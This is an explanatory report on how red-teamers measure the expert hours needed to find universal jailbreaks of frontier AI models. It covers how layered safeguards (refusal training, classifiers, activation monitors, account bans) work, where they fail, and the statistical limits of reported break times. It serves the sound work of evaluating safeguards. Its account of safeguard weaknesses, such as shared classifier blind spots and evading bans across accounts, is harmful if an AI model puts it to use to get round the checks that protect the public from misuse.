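# How much expert effort it takes to jailbreak successive frontier AI models

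## Universal jailbreaks and the safeguards they must defeat

A jailbreak is an input, or a sequence of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can write software, find flaws in it and explain laboratory work. Some of these abilities would also help someone plan a cyberattack or try to make a biological weapon. As safeguards, developers train the model to refuse such requests, run separate programs that block harmful exchanges, monitor use and close accounts.

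Red-teaming means attacking such a system, with authorisation, to find its weaknesses before malicious users do. Some red-teamers publish how long their attacks took. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gives 10 minutes of expert time for one system and over seven hours for another released six months later. Interpreting such figures requires knowing what the attackers were trying to achieve and which safeguards they faced.

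### Single bad answers, narrow jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

Suppose a company offers a cooking assistant and forbids it to help with baking. The assistant can answer questions about soups and salads, but not about bread, cakes or pastry. As a precaution, the company also blocks questions about flour. One user gets the oven temperature for scones, but the assistant refuses when he tries the same words again, so he has obtained only a single bad answer. Another user finds a narrow jailbreak, a wording that produces the scone recipe every time but fails on everything else. A third user finds a universal jailbreak, a technique that works for any baking question. She can use it for every step of making a three-tier wedding cake, including getting the recipe, working out quantities for eighty guests, learning why the sponge sank and keeping the top tier from sliding.

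A universal jailbreak generally means one attack that works across a wide range of forbidden requests in a misuse domain, so its finder can reuse it. The universal jailbreaks that UK AI Security Institute (AISI) testers report also extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a conference talk, UK AISI's Xander Davies compared such an attack to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information, and distinguished it from a model saying something toxic once.

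Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, as a buffer it calls the safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin, as when a user gets the cooking assistant to compare brands of flour. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to then as minor.

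The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for how broadly a jailbreak works, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The lowest level covers techniques that work for one specific action or target, and the highest covers those that carry over without redesign to at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack.

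The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks has already had practical consequences. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as narrow and says it found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in describing it that way. Its later account adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw, though Anthropic reports that every weaker model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

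A jailbreak that yields only one harmful answer can still be serious. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* describes a covert test by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, in which investigators put attack scenarios to four widely used chatbots. All four refused at first, but each produced a viable attack plan in under 12 hours. The investigators sought one plan from each chatbot and did not measure whether the same techniques would work across a wide range of other requests, so their result is not comparable with the times for universal jailbreaks.

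### One request through the layers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards around a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. If these safeguards covered baking instead of biological weapons, a question about puff pastry would meet the following obstacles.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI uses examples of forbidden requests to train the model to decline them, then tests it with all other safeguards switched off. On test prompts in the severe biological category, Sol responded acceptably 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but Sol also refused fewer harmless biology questions. Refusal training alone would have let through about 6% of these severe prompts, even before anyone tried rewording them to get past it.

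Meanwhile a classifier, a separate automated system, scans both the user's messages and the model's replies. It is fast and checks only whether the subject is sensitive. If so, it passes the exchange to a slower model that OpenAI trained to apply its written rules, and this model blocks any reply that breaks them. If the classifier fails to recognize a sensitive subject, the exchange never reaches the slower model.

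OpenAI tested this pair on a deliberately difficult set of examples. The system caught 94.8% of the cases it should have caught in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, scanning prompts caught 74.9% and scanning replies caught 79.8%. If the two scans had failed independently, together they would have missed about 5% (0.251 × 0.202), but the system missed 19.4%. Assuming all three numbers come from the same examples, the two scans mostly miss the same cases. Shared failures are a general problem for layered safeguards, because attackers search for inputs on which several layers fail at once. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make such failures rarer.

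The developer must also decide how much a classifier should block. Broader rules catch more disguised requests but also turn away more honest users. For its biology classifier, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a collection of rules that separate blocked content from allowed content. The rules were very broad at first, and Anthropic later added detailed exceptions for benign uses. When Fable 5's cyber classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead.

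Activation classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it computes a reply. OpenAI trains them to detect patterns that suggest harmful text is about to follow. When a classifier detects one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, and then either blocks the reply or resumes it. In principle, this could catch a pastry question whose wording hides that it is about pastry. It can fail if the pattern is unlike those in the classifier's training or if the separate check wrongly clears the text. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model, and at launch Sol and Terra had them but Luna did not.

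If a user still gets the recipe, there is a slower review. Automated systems search across conversations for patterns that no single exchange would reveal, such as a user who asks about butter on Monday, folding on Tuesday and oven steam on Wednesday. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5, partly so that its staff could study jailbreaks in this way. This review generally happens after the user has the answer, and spreading the questions over several accounts leaves less of a pattern in each.

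The last safeguard is account enforcement. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may examine it more closely, restrict what it can do, or suspend or ban it. OpenAI concedes that this approach is imprecise, because security researchers doing defensive work can look much like attackers. Enforcement also depends on identifying the user. A business that serves many people through OpenAI's API can attach an identifier for each of them. If it does not, OpenAI has a harder time distinguishing a troublesome user from the business's other customers.

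Anthropic calls the combination defence in depth. Most of it works only while the developer hosts the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the classifiers. UK AI Security Institute researchers note that users can also remove the trained refusals with few resources.

### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

Layered safeguards matter most when an attacker has to pass them many times. According to OpenAI, serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, as the model tries something, examines the result and tries again. In biology, OpenAI expects a malicious user would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. It therefore worries less about a jailbreak that works for a single task.

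If a project takes 100 exchanges and an attack gets each one past the safeguards with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 get through is *p*¹⁰⁰. That is 37% when *p* is 0.99 and 0.6% when *p* is 0.95. An attack that succeeds 19 times out of 20 therefore looks strong in a test of single questions but nearly always fails at least once in a project this long.

OpenAI goes further and argues that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if every exchange needs its own jailbreak. That holds if one failure ruins the whole attempt. An attacker who can simply retry needs on average 100/*p* attempts, or about 105 when *p* is 0.95, and the effort then grows only in proportion to the length of the project. Bans and cross-conversation review make retrying harder, because each blocked attempt leaves a record. Finding a hundred narrow jailbreaks would also take nearly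 17 hours at ten minutes each. A universal jailbreak saves the attacker most of this effort, since one search serves for every step. Anthropic similarly argues in its draft framework for rating jailbreaks that where harm depends on several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them.

Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable technique if one of its outputs is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. A tester who searches only for universal jailbreaks could miss such a technique.

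### The testers, and why they count hours

Several groups outside the developers test these safeguards. UK AISI attacks leading companies' systems and reports the flaws it finds so that the companies can fix them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June 2026 changes. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each model reliably, and published a ranking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public competition with UK AISI in which people attacked models in many situations. Outsiders also submit attacks to developers' bounty programmes, such as the one Anthropic opened for Fable 5 on HackerOne. Developers also hire private red-teaming firms, including four for GPT-5.6.

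By December 2025 UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so whether testers find one does not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. A more useful measure is how long testers take to find one. Davies calls this a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones, but it matches what developers say they are trying to achieve. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model and wants attackers to spend considerable time and effort finding them. Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or require a great deal of resources to produce.

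The safe industry reached a similar position long ago. Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, explains that no safe is impenetrable, and that safes differ in how long an intruder would take, what resources they would need and what evidence they would leave. The burglary standard of the American testing organisation UL (2009), formerly Underwriters Laboratories, has classes such as TL-15, TL-30 and TRTL-60X6, which require 15, 30 and 60 minutes of resistance. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the clock runs only while a tool touches the safe. The testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and may take a safe apart beforehand. AI testers often have a comparable advantage, called grey-box access, which means that they learn more about the safeguards than an ordinary user could, or face fewer restrictions.

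A security container can have different ratings for different kinds of attack. According to the DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers*, a Class 5 cabinet for classified American documents must withstand forced entry for 10 minutes, covert entry (which leaves traces that only an expert would notice) for 30 minutes, and surreptitious entry (which leaves none) for 20 hours. The DoD Lock Program elsewhere gives these times in man-minutes and man-hours, so they measure labour, as expert red-teaming hours do. Ratings for combination locks also account for the attacker's skill. Blaze reports that a Group 1 lock should resist an expert for at least 20 hours, while most commercial safes have Group 2 locks, which the trade considers secure only against non-experts.

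Blaze warns that the ratings are not guarantees. A better tool may open a safe sooner than the test suggests, and a burglar in the field may need far longer than the laboratory did. A government container rated at zero minutes, for example, can take an hour or more to open. Both cautions apply to jailbreak times. Jailbreaks differ from safecracking, however, because they can be reused. A burglar who has spent half an hour on one safe must spend about as long on the next, whereas a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find may take the next person a few seconds to copy. It then works for everyone who has it until the developer discovers and blocks it.

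## How attack effort is measured

Suppose the company that makes the cooking assistant hires two experienced red-teamers to look for a universal jailbreak. It gives them 20 forbidden baking questions and counts a technique as universal if it gets usable answers to at least 16. The testers use ordinary accounts and know which safeguards are running, and the company has switched off account bans. They work together and stop at the first technique that passes. After one hour they have a technique that gets usable answers to ten questions, all about scones and other simple bakes. After five hours they have another that gets usable answers to 16, so the company reports that breaking its safeguards took ten person-hours.

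Under other rules, the company could have reported ten minutes for the same assistant, or thirty hours, or no jailbreak at all.

### What counts as success

If the company had asked only about simple bakes, the testers would have finished after an hour and the figure would have been two person-hours. Real forbidden requests also vary in difficulty. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype of its classifiers, using ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. More than 30 reports contained a successful answer to the easiest question, but only four to the hardest. The paper recommends choosing questions that a malicious user would need answered.

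Attack effort also depends on how a request is worded. If a request is forbidden only because of the purpose the user states, an attacker can delete the purpose and ask an innocent question. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in half of their 360 requests by asking for technical details with little or no legitimate use. Two outside specialists rated each of these requests.

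The success threshold can change the result as much as the questions do. If the company had required 19 answers out of 20, the testers might have needed fifteen hours each, or thirty person-hours. In Anthropic's bounty, nine reports contained passing answers to more than six of the ten questions when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as the unguarded model's, no report contained more than five passing answers.

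| Programme | Forbidden requests | Success threshold |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, timed expert tests | Requests in one misuse domain, such as biology | A high rate of compliance, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards |
| Anthropic's bounty (Sharma and colleagues) | Ten CBRN questions | All ten, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives |
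| FAR.AI's ranking (Timm and colleagues) | 72 requests in each of five domains | At least 75% of the requests in one domain |

A technique that gets full answers to eight out of ten questions falls short of Anthropic's threshold, but the same success rate in one domain meets FAR.AI's. UK AISI describes its threshold in words rather than numbers, so it is hard to compare with either.

Luck affects results more when there are few requests. Timm and colleagues calculate that a tester needs 103 attempts to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, accepting a 5% risk of passing the weaker attack and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger one.

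FAR.AI grades answers with three automated graders and counts an answer only if all three accept it. When its staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. In biology, the graders missed 33% of the successful ones. If those misses were spread evenly across answers, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only about 67% and fail the 75% threshold. They evidently are not, because the test still found ten universal biological jailbreaks for one model, Grok 4.3. Even so, missed successes make a system look harder to break than it is.

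Attackers can also exploit lenient grading. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports in the bounty mostly relied on this, earning points for answers much less useful than an unguarded model's.

Testers must also decide which failures to count. One bounty participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced the result to a fault in how it had deployed the classifiers. The fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after a classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues exclude this case and report that nobody found a universal jailbreak. That is reasonable for a test of the classifiers, but a test of the whole deployed system should count the case, because a malicious user would not care which part had failed.

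### Attackers, access and bans

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives two times, ten minutes and seven hours, that measure different kinds of work. According to the UK AI Security Institute, testers spent the ten minutes finding and applying a publicly known vulnerability, and the seven hours developing a new attack. The institute also expects that a novice would take far longer than an expert to develop a new attack like this.

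Timm and colleagues give some idea of how much experience helps. They assembled attacks from known techniques, chosen either at random or by one experienced red-teamer. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. A novice would presumably choose better than chance, so the gap between novices and experts is probably smaller.

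Information about a system can save attackers much of their work. If the baking testers had not known which safeguards were running, they might have spent three hours each finding out, raising the figure from ten person-hours to 16. Anthropic described its system's architecture to the bounty participants. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. Sharma and colleagues point out that a real attacker without scientific training would struggle to tell a correct answer from a plausible one, so this feedback made the participants' task easier.

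A test result also applies only to the version the testers attacked. If the cooking company sold its assistant to restaurants without the block on flour, as it might, testers would learn little about the restaurant version from ten hours of attacking the public app. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report on each major deployment configuration separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

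Account bans add work that many tests leave out. Suppose the baking testers sent 400 messages and the assistant blocked 140 of them. If the company closed an account after every 25 blocked messages, the testers would have lost five accounts. Replacing each one in half an hour would add 2.5 person-hours, bringing the total to 12.5. If the company also recognised their payment card, they might need much longer. Bans would probably change the testers' behaviour too, since they would have a reason to practise on another company's model before risking an account.

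### Units and stopping rules

The same ten person-hours took five hours of clock time, or two calendar days if the testers started in the afternoon and finished the next morning. The attack took 400 queries, which cost $20 in usage fees at five cents each. The testers' wages cost $1,000 at $100 an hour. The attack used no GPU-hours, the usual measure of time on the specialised chips that run AI models, because the testers ran no models of their own. An automated attack might take a few minutes of someone's attention and thousands of queries, so its person-hours would be low and its usage fees high.

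FAR.AI measures attack effort in dollars. Its figures cover the fees that an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit would pay to use the model. For attackers without the toolkit, Timm and colleagues consider the figures useful for comparing models but not as an absolute price.

Person-hours are often estimates as well. For Anthropic's bounty, Sharma and colleagues divided time into equal blocks and counted every block in which a participant used the system as time worked. This method counts a whole block for a single message and misses time spent planning away from the system. To correct for such errors, they paid participants to report their own hours and adjusted the estimates to match. They arrived at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warn that this may be too high if participants exaggerated. Their headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is near the bottom of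 that range.

Finally, the measured effort depends on when someone decides the search is over. If the company had paid for only four hours of each tester's time, it could have truthfully announced that experts found no universal jailbreak in eight person-hours, even though the same testers would have found one an hour later. If it had instead counted the time they spent confirming the jailbreak on 100 new questions, at a minute per question, this would have added nearly two hours.

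How the attacker tests candidates also affects the estimated cost. FAR.AI's standard estimate is for an attacker who tries each candidate attack on eight requests, drops it if it fails more than half of them, and otherwise pays for a full test. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes the full test. For Grok 4.5, the median estimate across the five domains is $164. With the same model and attacks, it rises to $925 if the attacker gives every candidate the full test.

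Rewards can also make attackers stop early. Anthropic paid for answers that were at least half as detailed as those from an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found more powerful attacks with enough incentive.

### What UK AISI asks of a safeguard test

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers. The first is to state what their safeguards must achieve, preferably including which attackers they must stop and what the developers are assuming. For the cooking assistant, the requirement might be that a hobby baker with one paid account cannot get help with a wedding cake. The ten-hour test does not directly show whether the assistant meets that requirement, because it used two professionals whom the company could not ban.

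Next, developers describe the safeguards they plan to use. UK AISI sorts these into three types. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep dangerous users out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. A test that doesn't ban users leaves out part of this protection, so its result doesn't measure the safeguards as a whole.

Developers then gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, which can come from red-teaming, running the safeguards on existing collections of requests, or automated attacks. Red-teamers may attack the whole system or one part of it. UK AISI wants third parties to gather evidence themselves or assess the developer's evidence. In the baking test, an outside assessor could ask why the company chose those 20 questions and whether 16 answers are enough.

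In the fourth step, developers plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can make an old result obsolete. Finally, they decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write a justification. UK AISI favours letting relevant third parties criticise the justification and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

These steps would make a test easier to interpret, but two developers could follow them and still produce figures that nobody can compare. GovAI says there is still no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. It calls for shared benchmarks and standard reporting of how easily attackers can bypass safeguards.

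### What an unsuccessful search can establish

Testers who find no jailbreaks have no time to success to report, but they can still put a limit on how easy success is likely to be if they assume that attackers find jailbreaks at a constant rate. Let *r* be the average number of finds per hour, so that the average wait for the first find is 1/*r* hours. If each hour is divided into *n* short slices, the chance of a find in any slice is *r*/*n*, and the chance of finding nothing in *H* hours is (1 − *r*/*n*)^(*nH*). This approaches exp(−*rH*) as the slices become shorter.

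If the baking testers would find a jailbreak every ten person-hours on average, *r* is 0.1 per person-hour. A company that stopped the test after eight person-hours would then have a chance of exp(−0.8), or about 45%, of being able to announce that the testers had found no jailbreak.

The bound comes from working this calculation backwards. Suppose a search of *H* hours has found nothing. The probability of that result is exp(−*rH*), which falls as *r* rises and reaches 5% when *rH* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If *r* were above 3/*H*, at least 95% of searches this long would have found something. Therefore 3/*H* is the 95% upper limit on *r*, and *H*/3 is the corresponding lower limit on the average time needed to find something. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

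If 3,000 hours of effort produce no find, the upper limit on the rate is one find per 1,000 hours, so the average time per find is at least 1,000 hours. For the estimated 4,720 hours spent on Anthropic's bounty, the lower limit on the average time is about 1,580 hours, or about 1,080 and 2,480 hours at the ends of the estimate's 90% interval. These limits apply to attacks that meet the bounty's threshold against one prototype, which Sharma and colleagues say refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

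Safeguards that take 1,000 hours to break on average will often fail sooner. Under the same statistical model, attackers have about a 10% chance of success in the first 105 hours and a 63% chance by hour 1,000. Timm and colleagues apply the rule of three to candidate attacks instead of hours. For models on which they found no universal jailbreak, they write that, if one exists, they are 95% confident an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find it in a given domain, but their calculation gives a lower bound only on the average spending. If the true average were exactly $14,200, about 63% of attackers would succeed for less.

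Even a successful search can leave a lot of uncertainty. Under the constant-rate model, a single jailbreak found after seven hours is compatible with a true average search time anywhere from about two hours to about 280, at 95% confidence. If testers attack two equally strong systems once each, there is about a 5% chance that one search takes at least 40 times as long as the other. UK AISI's times of ten minutes and seven hours differ by about that factor. Luck alone would seldom produce such a large difference, but with only one time for each system, the true ratio could be far from 40.

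### Where the constant-rate model fails

Adding up everyone's hours counts a beginner's hour the same as an expert's. Anthropic's bounty had an estimated 183 active participants, including professional red-teamers, academics and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues defined active participants as those who had sent at least 15 queries and run into the classifiers at least three times. Suppose experts contribute 300 hours of a 3,000-hour search and the other participants have almost no chance of success. The search then amounts to 300 expert hours, and the lower limit on an expert's average time falls from 1,000 hours to 100.

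Attackers also learn, but in the constant-rate model, someone who has studied a filter for a week is no more likely to succeed in the next hour than someone who has just started. Real attackers can build on what they discover, so 3,000 hours from one person may achieve more than an hour each from 3,000 people. If the active participants did nearly all the work in Anthropic's bounty, they averaged about 26 hours each. If a new technique takes one person 40 hours to develop, a crowd whose members all stop after 26 hours will never find it, however large the crowd is, but one persistent attacker could.

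Known attacks distort measurements of effort. Attackers usually try them first, so their chance of success is highest at the start and drops once these attacks have failed. If 183 people each spend two hours on the same public techniques, they add 366 hours to the total but cover little more than one person could in two hours. A quick success with a known attack is also weak evidence of how long attackers will need after the developer blocks it. Testers can reveal both problems by recording time spent on known and new attacks separately and publishing each attacker's hours alongside the total.

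## Expert hours against biological-misuse safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading AI systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the time needed to break them rose 40-fold, from ten minutes for the earlier system to over seven hours for the later one. UK AISI reports a 98% success rate for the publicly known attack that broke the earlier system, and 89% for the new and more complex attack that broke the later one.

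### What the two tests compared

The institute doesn't name the systems or their developers, so readers cannot tell whether the same company made both. If different companies did, part of the difference may come from the companies rather than from six months of progress. Elsewhere in the report, biology jailbreaks took 30 minutes for one recent model and five hours for another from a different company.

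An attack counted as successful once it got a "high rate" of compliance with forbidden requests, and 89% was evidently high enough. If the threshold had been 95%, the second search would have had to continue, and the ratio would have been larger.

The institute describes the two attacks as performing similarly, which is fair for single questions. Over a project of 20 independent requests, however, the first attack would succeed on every request about 67% of the time, and the second only about 10%.

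The UK AI Security Institute also warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the answer may be inaccurate or unusable by a novice. Biology is one of the most heavily defended domains, and the institute often found jailbreaks for other harmful requests much more easily.

The testers may also have improved between the two tests. Davies says his team responds to each improvement in safeguards by developing more sophisticated attacks. If they had improved by the second test, they could do more in an hour than in the first, and the 40-fold figure understates how much harder the later system was to break.

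### How uncertain the 40-fold figure is

UK AISI publishes no margin of error for the ratio. The calculation below, which is not the institute's, derives one from the constant-rate model.

Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the true average times that testers would need to break the two systems. Under the model, each observed time is the true average multiplied by a random factor that represents luck:

*t*₁ = *m*₁*L*₁ and *t*₂ = *m*₂*L*₂

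Each luck factor averages 1 and exceeds any value *x* with probability exp(−*x*). Dividing the second time by the first gives:

*t*₂/*t*₁ = (*m*₂/*m*₁) × (*L*₂/*L*₁)

The observed ratio is therefore the true ratio multiplied by a ratio of luck factors. To find how far luck can distort the result, suppose first that *L*₁ equals *x*. The chance that *L*₂ is more than *k* times as large is exp(−*kx*). Averaging this over all possible values of *x*, which have probability density exp(−*x*), gives:

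∫₀^∞ exp(−*x*) exp(−*kx*) d*x* = 1/(1 + *k*)

This equals 2.5% when *k* is 39. By symmetry, there is also a 2.5% chance that *L*₁ is more than 39 times *L*₂. So in 95% of such pairs of tests, luck raises or lowers the ratio by a factor of at most 39. A table of the F distribution with 2 and 2 degrees of freedom gives the same number.

Seven hours is 420 minutes, so the observed ratio is 42. The 95% interval for the true ratio runs from 42/39, or about 1.1, to 42 × 39, or about 1,600. The data are therefore consistent with the later system being anywhere from barely harder to break than the earlier one to more than a thousand times harder.

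More tests would narrow the interval quickly. If testers had independently found five jailbreaks on each system, and the average times still differed by a factor of 42, the interval would run from about 11 to 156. With ten on each, it would run from about 17 to 103.

This analysis assumes that the institute did not choose the pair because of its results. The institute presents the two tests as an example and does not explain how it selected them. If testers attacked ten equally strong systems once each, there would be about a 48% chance that the slowest search took at least 42 times as long as the fastest. A pair chosen afterwards for its large gap could therefore suggest that safeguards had improved when the difference was due to chance.

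On the other hand, the constant-rate model probably exaggerates the role of luck in the ten-minute test. Applying a known attack is mostly a matter of following set steps, and a second expert would probably have taken about as long. If we treat the ten minutes as fixed, only the length of the seven-hour search is uncertain. Its true average lies between about two and 280 hours, so the ratio lies between about 11 and 1,700.

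The seven-hour search may also have been less random than assumed. If the new attack required three equally hard discoveries in sequence, good luck with one would often offset bad luck with another. The 95% interval for the average time would then shrink to between about three and 34 hours, and the ratio would lie between about 17 and 200. Unless the institute selected the pair for its contrast, the later system therefore probably took several times as much expert effort to break, but the evidence is too weak to establish that the factor was close to 40.

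One pair of systems also does not establish a rate of progress. If the 40-fold increase had repeated, the next system would have taken 280 hours to jailbreak, and the one after that over 11,000. The institute says readers should not treat its report as a forecast.

### What a new attack adds to the comparison

The later system probably resisted the public attacks that the tester knew, since an expert who could break it with one of those would be unlikely to spend seven hours inventing another. The ratio leaves this out, although it affects how many people could have broken each system. Anyone able to find and follow a public description might have broken the earlier system, whereas the later one required someone who could invent an attack, at least until that attack became public.

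The ten minutes also exclude the time spent inventing the public attack. If that took five hours, the first jailbreak would have taken five hours and ten minutes in total, and the second about 1.4 times as long. Nobody has published the inventor's time, so it is unknown how the two systems compare in the effort needed to invent an attack.

A fairer comparison would measure how long it takes to find new attacks on both systems after their developers had blocked all the public ones. This would show how hard the safeguards are to break. A separate test could measure how quickly each developer blocks attacks that become public, which would show how well it maintains its safeguards.

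### Tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

UK AISI's longest publicly described campaign against biological safeguards began in May 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute attacked the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testing started again. The two teams met about once a week.

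By September, the institute had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or its policy enforcement, and others led it to retrain its classifiers. Several weaknesses were configuration faults that let harmful material into or out of the system without triggering moderation.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. UK AISI carried out the early rounds on an older model, o3, with earlier safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it patched all seven and would give UK AISI the updated system for further testing.

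For GPT-5, OpenAI reports that UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's trained refusals without making its answers less capable. A separate monitor flagged the resulting text, but one of the jailbreaks got past every safeguard, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card.

OpenAI does not report how many hours UK AISI spent on either product. It does give hours for some of the private testers:

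| System | Testers | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Three weaknesses that overcame some layers but not all |
| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | Several partial weaknesses, and a possible way past the monitor that badly degraded the answers |
| GPT-5 | 19 contractors with biology PhDs | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 reported jailbreaks, three of them with practically useful information |

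OpenAI calculates that each report in the last campaign took about 8.2 hours of work. This is close to UK AISI's seven hours, but a report is a much weaker result than the one UK AISI timed. Only three of the 46 reports contained information that OpenAI considered specific and useful enough to help develop a biological weapon, or about one for every 127 hours of work. OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked all three.

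The contractors therefore reported no attack that delivered useful information past every layer. The rule of three gives a lower limit of about 127 hours on the average time to find one, the same number by coincidence. But only half the group had substantial experience attacking OpenAI's models in this way, and OpenAI chose the other half for their knowledge of computational biology. Counting only the experienced half's hours would lower the limit to about 63. The contractors also shared discoveries as they worked, so their searches were not independent.

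FAR.AI spent 80 hours without finding a high-quality, complete jailbreak, which gives a lower limit of about 27 hours on the average time to find one. UK AISI did find a complete jailbreak, so the weakness existed while other experts were missing it.

Access may explain much of the difference. OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal rules on biological misuse and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. The institute could also read the monitor's step-by-step reasoning, which would help testers see why something was blocked. OpenAI switched off account bans and, at times, individual safeguards so that the testers could examine one part of the system at a time. But UK AISI also had about three months for testing. Without a count of the hours it spent, it is impossible to tell how much of its success came from better access and how much from a longer search.

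### Account bans, patches and fixed tests

UK AISI thought the collaboration had substantially strengthened the safeguards. Towards the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that it would probably notice a malicious user doing this through usage monitoring and eventually ban them.

There is some direct evidence that the bans work, at least against people who are not trying to avoid them. While testing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement process, which flagged every red-teamer active in that period. Staff then reviewed and banned their accounts. The red-teamers presumably had little reason to disguise their activity, so the result is weaker evidence that bans would stop someone who spreads the work across several accounts.

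*ChatGPT Agent*, a post in the newsletter ailabwatch, doubts that banning users will be effective. It adds that now that OpenAI has patched the seven attacks, nobody knows how hard it is to find another.

A simple model shows why we can't judge from the number of patches alone how much longer the next weakness will take to find. Suppose a system starts with *N* weaknesses, and testers are equally likely to find any of them in the next hour. After the developer patches seven, *N* − 7 remain, so the average wait for the next find grows by a factor of *N*/(*N* − 7). If the system started with eight weaknesses, the next one takes eight times as long to find, but if it started with 100, the next one takes only about 8% longer.

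Recording the hours spent before each discovery would have helped show whether many easy weaknesses remained. A sharp rise in the time between discoveries would suggest that few were left, and steady times would suggest that there were still many. This evidence would be imperfect, because some weaknesses are harder to find than others, and one patch may fix several or create a new one.

OpenAI also tests refusals with a fixed set of difficult prompts written by red-teamers with biology-related PhDs. Without other safeguards, o3 responded safely to 82.9% of the prompts, ChatGPT agent to 87.9% and GPT-5's main reasoning model to 92.1%. The share of unsafe responses fell by more than half between o3 and GPT-5, but UK AISI still found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's refusals. A fixed set of prompts doesn't test how a model handles an attacker who tries something else after a failed attempt.

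CAISI also had early access to both products. Its published findings on ChatGPT agent concern computer security rather than biological misuse. OpenAI reports that CAISI found two security flaws and combined them with an attack on the AI itself. About half the time, this would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI says that CAISI also evaluated GPT-5's safeguards, but does not describe what CAISI found about the biological ones.

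### Claude models and the tests of 2026

UK AISI also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the system whose prototype Anthropic's bounty participants attacked. Davies says his team found attacks and worked with Anthropic to fix them, but does not say how many or how long they took.

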